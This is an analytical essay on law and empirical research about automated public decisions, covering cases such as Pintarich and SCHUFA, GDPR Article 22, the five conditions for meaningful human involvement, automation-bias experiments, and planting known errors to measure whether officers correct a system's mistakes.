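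Under the guidance, agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before proposing to automate decisions that involve discretion or evaluation, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. Senate committees also look for such proposals in bills. Australia thus relies on parliamentary scrutiny to decide whether discretionary decisions may be automated, while Germany has a general rule in section 35a. If parliament passes a bill that allows it, the deeming rule will attribute an automated discretionary decision to an official, just as it does a simple calculation.

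### The letter that was not a decision

In 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An authorised officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich and the accountant, then typed information into a computer template. The system produced a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, and it went out without Celantano reading it.

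The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as including an estimate of the interest. That was about A$318,000 less than the total debt. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that most of the interest was still due.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest under this law requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive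 so much, and he had not known that the letter would mention interest.

The majority took its test from an earlier case about whether a refugee tribunal member who had made up his mind had done enough to make his decision final. Pintarich's case raised the opposite problem, because the tax office had sent out a result that nobody had chosen. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every context, and that the outcome could seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but it thought that agencies would rarely send out a result nobody had chosen.

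Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted this because people and automated systems increasingly make decisions together. He wrote that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was handling the request and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without reading it, he would still have made a decision.

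Kerr also pointed out that the tax office accepted part of the letter as its decision. It agreed that Celantano had given Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but denied that he had decided to waive the interest. Kerr thought the two matters were intertwined, but the majority answered that they were separate and that Celantano had made up his mind only about the date.

Kerr has the better argument about attribution. The letter came from the tax office, in the name of an official with the relevant power, and Pintarich could not know what Celantano was thinking. The majority has a point about human decision, because nobody had decided to waive the interest. But the court had to settle both questions under the single term "decision", so the majority's requirement of a mental process also released the office from its own letter, which protected the authority against the citizen.

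The case is a limited precedent for full automation because Celantano handled the file and started the process, and the template added words he did not intend. Kerr noted that some laws, such as section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, already let computer programs make decisions that stand as an agency's own. *Pintarich* would be difficult to apply to such laws, since deeming rules typically apply to "a decision" that the program has made. If every decision needed a mental process, the program would have made no decision to attribute to the agency. The sensible answer is that parliament meant to dispense with the mental process in those cases.

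On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). Australia has no general statute on automated decisions yet. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 acts that authorise them, with provisions that are not entirely consistent. The department is developing a common framework in response to the inquiry into Robodebt.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight, a power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right of review. Her main example is aged care, where, by her account, an algorithm made the final decisions on funding for most of a year and staff could not override its mistakes. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according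 to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website. The bill's main measures, as she describes them, would strengthen supervision and review but would not require a person to make each decision in the first place.

### Powers that a minister must exercise personally

Before computers made decisions, courts sometimes held that attributing a decision to the right minister was not enough. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider representations about a proposed development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. He relied on a summary. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes Justice Burchett's view that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he had to understand and evaluate them himself.

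Pasquale thinks courts should use such doctrines to stop officials from signing reasons written by AI. This approach would work where a statute requires the minister to consider something, as the one in *Tickner* did. It would be harder to apply to an ordinary power that an official may exercise under the *Carltona* rule. Pasquale accepts that a minister with 700 pages of submissions need not read every page, so a court would also have to decide how much help to allow.

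The UK Supreme Court considered a stronger personal duty in *R v Adams* in 2020. In July 1973, during the conflict in Northern Ireland, a junior minister made an interim custody order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. Decades later, he argued that his detention had been unlawful because the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had not personally considered his case.

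Under the *Carltona* rule, the junior minister's decision would normally have counted as Whitelaw's. But the Supreme Court held that Whitelaw had to exercise this power himself, and it quashed the convictions. The legislation allowed the Secretary of State to make an order if it appeared to him that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism, and a separate paragraph allowed a junior minister to sign the order. Lord Kerr reasoned that there was little point in separating making the order from signing it if a junior minister could do both. He also relied on the seriousness of detention without trial, and saw no evidence that deciding personally would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

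A person did decide to detain Adams, so the order would have satisfied a reserve of humanity. It failed because the legislation required a particular person to decide. A reserve of humanity is less demanding, since any competent official will do, but it also depends on who actually considered the matter, which a signature in the minister's name cannot establish.

Parliament later passed the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023. Section 46 treats these interim custody orders as valid even though a junior minister made them, and section 47 blocks related compensation claims. The act could attribute the decision to Whitelaw fifty years later, though he had never considered the case. In February 2024, the High Court in Belfast declared parts of both sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration does not repeal an act, and in October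 2025 the government introduced a bill with new provisions on the same orders.

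## When does a human step count as taking the decision?

A human step counts as taking the decision if, before the outcome takes effect, a person considers the individual case, forms their own reasons and is free to choose the outcome. A person whose step has no real influence on the outcome is only nominally involved, even if they sign the decision.

Most of the law on this question comes from data protection. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply when the process includes a genuine human step. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out which human steps count.

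### The bar in Article 22 and its exceptions

The ban in Article 22(1) covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a covered decision. The article is worded as a right, but in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) reads it as a general prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this reading in 2023.

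The article allows full automation in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under the second, the authorising law has to provide the safeguards. The preamble lists human intervention among them, but a preamble is not binding on its own. Public offices mostly rely on the second exception, so whether a welfare claimant can reach a human being may depend on how carefully a national parliament wrote the statute.

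Ponce Solé reads the ban on fully automated decisions as a reserve of humanity because, where it applies, no amount of testing or monitoring makes a fully automated refusal lawful. Once an exception applies, the law no longer requires a person to decide, only to supervise. For example, if a bank's customer has validly consented, software may refuse the loan, and an employee reviews the refusal only if the customer asks.

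An organisation can sometimes qualify for an exception, for example by asking for consent on an application form. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent is hardly free to refuse. The contract exception is more useful to companies, and the EU is now reconsidering its wording.

### The proposed reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a wider package on data law, separate from the AI Act amendments that passed in July 2026. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

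Several national governments resisted too. A compromise text in April 2026 kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The text also clarified that, to treat automation as "necessary" for a contract, a company would not have to show that only a computer could make the decision.

That clarification matters because an employee can decide almost any loan application, given enough time, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. Under the compromise, a bank could argue that automation is necessary even though it has staff who could do the work. The prohibition would remain, but it might protect fewer loan applicants.

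The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides can negotiate only after that, and Article 22 remains unchanged until they agree on a law.

### The regulators' test

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer's profile of each customer without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

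Levitina points out that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the human decision. She also identifies an incentive for companies to treat their processes as human, since they may then conclude that they need not tell people about the automation. People who don't know about the software are unlikely to ask whether the employee did anything, so purely nominal involvement can go unnoticed.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has produced the most detailed guidance on how to meet the test, and published the final version in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance's four groups of factors: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The earlier consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains them with examples.

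On information, the draft treats it as a warning sign if assessors cannot judge whether facts outside the algorithm are relevant. The decision might then still count as solely automated. An algorithm may flag an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma, or an empty address field when the person has a protected address. An assessor who sees only the fraud score will not catch either mistake.

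To be competent, assessors should understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and have the knowledge and skills to make the decision themselves. The draft suggests asking whether they could decide without the algorithm. If the work is too specialised for one person to have both kinds of knowledge, the authority suggests a team in which the people who decide the cases work with colleagues who understand the system.

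Formal authority can also be useless in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert is linked to the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. In another, an insurance intermediary tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors may have plenty of time and information, but their employer has partly settled the outcome before they open the claim.

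The authority declines to set a minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision. It pays more attention to the order in which assessors see information. People tend to hold on to the first thing they see, so an assessor who first reads "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file differently. The draft recommends having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with it. It also recommends mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that assessors cannot assume everyone they assess is suspicious.

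The authority does not assume that adding a person improves the decision. People have biases too, and the authority accepts in the draft that avoiding those biases may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm.

### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes an earlier computer result leaves the person at the end of the process with little to decide. In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. The applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

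The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score was itself an automated individual decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to give any explanation but would lack the information to do so. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

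The judgment does not define "strongly". Suppose one loan officer refuses everyone below a fixed score, while another reads bank statements, talks to applicants and sometimes lends to people with low scores. The first officer adds nothing to the score, and the second probably makes her own decisions. It is harder to classify a third officer who considers everything carefully but usually follows the score because he thinks it is the best evidence available.

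The third officer would satisfy a reserve of humanity, since he has considered each applicant and reached his own view. Article 22 can be stricter on this point. Because he also drew strongly on the score, it might still apply to the agency that produced the score. This follows the interpretation of the judgment in a Dutch government letter of March 2025, published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), under which there is an automated decision if the outcome mainly depends on the score, even though a person takes the final decision.

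The same letter deals with software that selects people for checks, such as tax audits. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that the government could use such software without a special law, provided there were safeguards against discrimination. The main condition, as summarised in a cabinet letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, is that any consequences for the person must begin only after meaningful human intervention.

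This is a sensible place for the human step if selection has no serious consequences of its own. But an audit can take a small business weeks of work even if the inspector finds nothing, and in its later draft the regulator accepts that further investigation can significantly affect someone. If an inspector opens an audit whenever the software selects a taxpayer, and the audit is burdensome enough, the human judgement at the end comes too late.

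The condition has also been hard to meet. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet prove it did. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked it to submit a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its selection tools against the law.

### Uber and Ola

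Proof was also decisive in a case about Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber had closed their accounts after its software flagged apparent fraud. Uber said specialist employees in Kraków had investigated the flags and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's description of this process and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

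In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had provided too little evidence of what they did and how qualified they were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Having two employees sign off did not help, because a second person who looks at the same fraud signal for a few seconds adds little to the first person's review.

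Uber had to produce evidence of what its employees had done, because it was the party that knew how they worked. The court did not need to find that they had done nothing. An organisation that relies on human involvement would therefore be wise to record what its assessors read, whom they contacted and why they reached their conclusion.

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court considered processes with less human involvement. It found that Article 22 covered Ola's automated scoring of drivers for likely fraud and the earnings profiles that influenced which drivers got work. Ola had to explain how these worked. The two rulings suggest that courts will look at each decision separately, since a company may use human investigators for account closures but not for allocating rides.

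Drivers used their right of access to personal data to find out how the companies had treated them. A proposed EU reform may weaken that right. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the reform would reduce data protection for all workers. If so, drivers could find it harder to prove that a company had broken the prohibition in Article 22, even if the prohibition itself stayed the same.

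### Reviewing passenger matches

A rule can also explicitly require a person to examine each computer result. Under an EU directive of 2016, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

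In June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive in Case C-817/19 but interpreted it strictly. Under its interpretation, staff must individually review every positive match by non-automated means before passing it to the police. A practical reason for this requirement was that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected the matches of at least five out of six people the computers had identified.

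The Court also said that reviewers may pass on a match only if they find grounds to reasonably suspect the passenger of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. National rules must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, partly to prevent discrimination, and the unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the computer's result, the police should give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

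This is more demanding than confirming that a name on a booking matches a name on a list. A correctly matched passenger might still have an innocent reason for the journey. The reviewer has to judge whether the suspicion is justified, and that judgment determines whether the unit tells the police about the passenger.

After a reviewer decides that a suspicion is reasonable, the police must still decide whether to act on it, for example by making an arrest. Like the AI Act's rules on biometric matches, the directive forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of the automated processing.

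The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that people might be unable to work out why such a system had selected a particular passenger. A reviewer could then look for other evidence against the passenger but could not properly assess the grounds for the selection.

### Britain's definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

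The definition puts the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into law. The words "in the taking of the decision" also helpfully exclude an employee who becomes involved only after a complaint. But the Act attaches a weaker consequence to the absence of a person.

For most personal data, the Act no longer limits fully automated decisions to cases involving a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. An employer can now rely on its legitimate interests to let software reject job applicants, if it meets the GDPR's ordinary conditions for using that ground. It must tell applicants about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

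The old approach still largely applies to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Fully automated decisions that use such data need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation. The Act also bars fully automated decisions when an organisation relies on one of the new "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime.

For ordinary data, Britain has therefore moved from reserving decisions for humans, with exceptions, to generally permitting automated decisions, with safeguards. This is roughly the change EDRi feared in the EU. Rejected applicants in Britain can still have a person look at their case if they ask.

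The Act also lets the Secretary of State make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could give companies useful certainty, for example by stating that approving results in bulk never counts. They could also treat a brief check as enough. That would work like a deeming rule, because the law would treat a person as having been involved whether or not they had influenced anything.

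### Five conditions

The guidelines and cases support a checklist of five conditions, though no court has adopted it in this form. A person takes the decision only if all five are met:

1. **Power.** The person may choose any outcome the law allows, and can do so in practice without a penalty or a manager's veto.
2. **Information.** The person can see everything relevant to the case, including what the affected person has said and what the system left out.
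3. **Time.** The person has long enough to consider that information.
4. **Independent reasons.** The person can explain why this outcome is right without relying on the fact that the system proposed it.
5. **Position in the sequence.** The person acts before the outcome takes effect, and early enough that a previous score or selection has not already settled it.

Uber had trouble showing that it met the second and fourth conditions. Lenders using SCHUFA's scores had trouble with the fifth, because the score usually determined the outcome before an employee looked at the application. Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. For example, an assessor who has a whole day for each case still does not take the decision if she has no power to depart from the result.

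An official's reasons can be independent even if they match the system's every time, as long as she has examined the case and finds the system's reasons convincing. Similarly, the EDPS considers a process to be in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise the system accordingly.

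The fourth condition is the hardest to prove. A computer log can show that an officer had a file open for 12 minutes, but not what she thought about. An office could ask her to write a short note before she sees the proposed result, or occasionally ask her to explain a past decision. Neither method is perfect (she could write a careless note, for example), but both are better evidence than a signature.

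### A refusal that arrives already written

Language models make the fourth condition harder to meet, because they can supply the reasons as well as the result. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid a claimant by €2,400, and the law lets an officer waive repayment in cases of hardship. A language model reads the 60-page file and drafts a two-page refusal. According to the draft, the claimant failed to report a pay rise, has €3,000 in savings and could repay €100 a month. The draft needs only the officer's signature.

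She has the legal power to waive the debt, but that power is weaker than it appears if she can refuse a waiver with one click, while granting one requires a new letter and her manager's approval. The office could fix this by applying the same procedure to both outcomes, or by having the model prepare a letter for each.

The draft gives the officer only the information the model selected. Suppose page 43 of the file is a hospital letter showing that the claimant's child needs expensive care, and the draft does not mention it. If the officer checks every sentence of the draft against the file, she will find them all true and still miss the most important fact in the case. To consider all the relevant data, she has to read the file itself, or at least search it for reasons to waive the debt.

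That takes time. If she needs 20 minutes to read the file and the office allows five, she cannot meet the third condition, however conscientious she is. The office may be tempted to allow less time because the draft is so good.

The letter does not go out until she signs it, so she formally acts at the right point in the process. But she reads the model's conclusion before she has reached her own. Following the Dutch authority's advice on order, she could read the file and note whether she would waive the debt, and why, before opening the draft.

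Whether she has independent reasons depends on what she does next:

| What the officer does | Has she taken the decision? |
|---|---|
| Signs without opening the file | No |
| Corrects the wording and checks that the cited facts are true | No, because she has checked the letter without considering whether to waive the debt |
| Reads the draft, then the whole file, and concludes that the savings outweigh the hardship | Yes, though the draft may have influenced her |
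| Reads the file, decides to refuse, and then compares her reasons with the draft | Yes |
| Decides to refuse for two reasons and asks the model to write them up | Yes, if the letter contains only her reasons |

The officer who corrects the wording might satisfy the Italian formula "control, validate or refute", but she never considered whether this claimant should repay the money. In the last case, the office should watch for reasons that the model adds. If the letter gives a third reason that the officer never considered, that part of the explanation does not describe her decision.

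Senior officials have always signed letters drafted by junior colleagues, and many surely signed without reading much. But the junior colleague had at least considered the claimant's circumstances, which nobody has done when a senior official signs a language model's draft unread. A reserve of humanity usually allows any competent official to decide, so an office with a competent junior drafter may satisfy it where an office with a language model would not. Even then, the junior must have the power to decide, or the senior must genuinely consider the junior's work.

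### Deciding and reviewing

A later review can meet most of the five conditions, since the reviewer may have full power, the whole file, plenty of time and excellent reasons. But the review cannot turn the automated refusal into a human decision, because the refusal came first. If the reviewer considers the case afresh, the office has made two decisions, one automated and one human.

The difference matters most to people who never ask for a review. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 claims and 20 of the claimants request a review. Even if the reviewer corrects all 20 refusals, the other 80 people keep the wrong result. Some may not have understood the refusal letter, or may have assumed that the computer was right. Under a reserve, an official would have considered all 100 claims without anyone having to ask, although he or she might have made mistakes too.

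A review also starts from an existing refusal. The claimant has to explain why it is wrong, and the reviewer may ask only whether it was reasonable. An official who takes the first decision has no earlier result to defend. The law can reduce this difference by requiring the reviewer to start again, or by cancelling the automated decision as soon as the claimant objects, as Austria's new law does.

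People need to know what to dispute before they can ask for a useful review. Under the Dutch authority's draft guidelines, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an explanation should let people check whether the organisation used accurate data and used it lawfully. It should also let them exercise their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

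Article 22(3) does not expressly say that a person must hear the challenge. Levitina argues that a second automated system could not logically be the final judge of the first, so a human reviewer is always necessary. She also applies the regulators' test to this reviewer. An employee who only confirms that the software followed its rules would fail the test, because the claimant's complaint may be that the rules did not suit the case.

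Schwemer and Koivisto ask on Verfassungsblog what makes human intervention legitimate, and whether a person's mere presence is supposed to imply accountability. Correcting errors is enough to justify a review, and an organisation can measure how many errors are corrected. A reserve needs a further justification, because it requires a person to decide even the cases that the software would have got right.

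## Do people who see a machine's answer still decide?

People who see a machine's answer often still make up their own minds, but a wrong answer can lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone. They are also poor at telling a good system from a bad one. Researchers test this by deliberately giving professionals some wrong answers.

### Caseworkers and teachers with wrong answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a benefits office using a language model. In Los Angeles between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions each about food-stamp rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so that the chatbot was right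 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate averaged 76%. But on the questions for which the researchers had prepared a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38%. On the easy questions in that group, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, though there were only four of them.

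The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its real accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. They also ignored good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

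These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. About 37% failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers in real offices are distracted too. Officials who specialise in one benefit would probably catch more errors.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether it matters that a wrong answer comes from a machine. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw an exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw a pupil who had four right answers and deserved an 8, and others saw one who had a single right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest that an AI had.

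When the proposed grade was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the correct grade. The AI label increased that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Each teacher graded only one exercise, and no real pupil was affected. But the result is worrying for a benefits office, because harsh errors are the ones that hurt claimants. If officers behave like these teachers, they will correct wrongful refusals less thoroughly when a computer proposes them.

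Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Radiologists might lose trust sooner in a real product that made that many errors.

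### Recruiters and lenders who resisted the advice

People also reject a machine's answers, sometimes for bad reasons. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment on this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

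About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

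Yet the discriminatory AI changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not, however, remove bias based on nationality. A group of people can therefore reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still adopt its bias.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the bias against women came from the AI and the professionals failed to stop it. The experiment was also artificial, since payments averaged about €6 or less and the professionals knew only six things about each applicant.

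In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave too little weight to an AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An officer who behaved this way might skim the file because the program's confidence was high, then overrule the program on a hunch.

Others follow a machine selectively, when its answer fits what they already believe. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found signs of this in an earlier study, where participants were readier to follow advice that matched a stereotype, but not when they tested civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but these experiments still provide little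 evidence that officials defer selectively.

The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias but does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Training staff only to distrust the computer could make them reject more correct results. Gosciak and colleagues have a similar worry about warnings on chatbots.

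### Judges with scores and judges with drafts

Judges seem to defer less than caseworkers, at least to risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, found no evidence that judges rely too much on such scores. Its best evidence is a field trial (n = 1,891) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, the first to randomise whether judges saw a computer's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors in predicting reoffending as judges who did not see it.

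The judges would have made many of the same decisions without the assessment, so the 70% figure does not show how many decisions it determined. The trial could detect the assessment's effect on errors only because it had a comparison group.

Scores do influence some sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. The recommendations made these offenders 16% more likely to avoid prison for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, but racial bias persisted.

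*Man and machine* also describes research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom made better predictions than the algorithm they overrode. Those who did better were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. Judges who override the algorithm equally often can therefore differ in whether they correct errors or add them.

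Unlike a risk score, a language model can write the whole judgment. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. It used JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani law. Most of the judges received the assistant and training in how to use it. Smaller groups received either the assistant and a general course on technology or the course alone.

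In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little guidance on its contents.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of participation, and the rate of appeals did not rise. These results are good for litigants, but they do not show whether the judges or the model decided the cases. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's answers to test whether judges would catch them, and it may take years before they can see how many judgments higher courts reverse. A fifth of the prompts asked for the right decision. Some judges may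 have let the model decide, but others might have asked only to test a view they had already formed, so the model did not necessarily decide a fifth of the cases.

Training seems to have helped, since judges who had learned to use JudgeGPT made the decision themselves more often and then asked the model to carry it out. Some American judges also work this way. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports on a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once. Rodriguez, a Texas judge who co-authored the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

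### Why a low override rate proves little

In Poland's employment offices, clerks reportedly changed the computer's category for a job seeker in well under 1% of cases, which could mean that they were rubber-stamping. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the program, which the EDPS considers a classic case of automation bias.

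Both suspicions may be right, especially in Poland, where clerks had little time and some managers discouraged changes. But the override rate cannot confirm them, because it depends on three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of the system's results that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the officer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct results that the officer wrongly changes. Suppose that two offices each handle 1,000 files:

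| | Good system, careful officer | Bad system, passive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the system | 10 | 200 |
| Errors the officer corrects | 8 | 8 |
| Correct results the officer wrongly changes | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 4 | 194 |

The careful officer corrects 80% of the errors she could have, and the passive officer corrects 4%. But both change ten results, so a manager who looked only at the override rate would think they were equally good.

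A high rate of overriding the AI would not prove much either. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against it without preventing discrimination.

### Planting known errors

An office can measure *c* directly by mixing files with known wrong results into the ordinary work. If it plants 50, the careful officer should correct about 40 and the passive officer about two. Ten planted errors would almost always be enough to tell these two apart, but the office would need more than 200 to detect a smaller difference reliably, such as between officers who catch 80% and 70%.

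The office should also count how often officers change correct results, since an officer who rejected every result would catch every planted error. It should plant both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, because the Greek teachers treated harsh and generous errors differently. It is safest to plant these errors in closed cases, so that no claimant receives a planted refusal.

The errors need to resemble those the system makes. If a language model drafts the refusals, a draft that adds up a claimant's income incorrectly is too easy a test. A draft that omits an important fact, like the refusal that left out the hospital letter, would be a better one.

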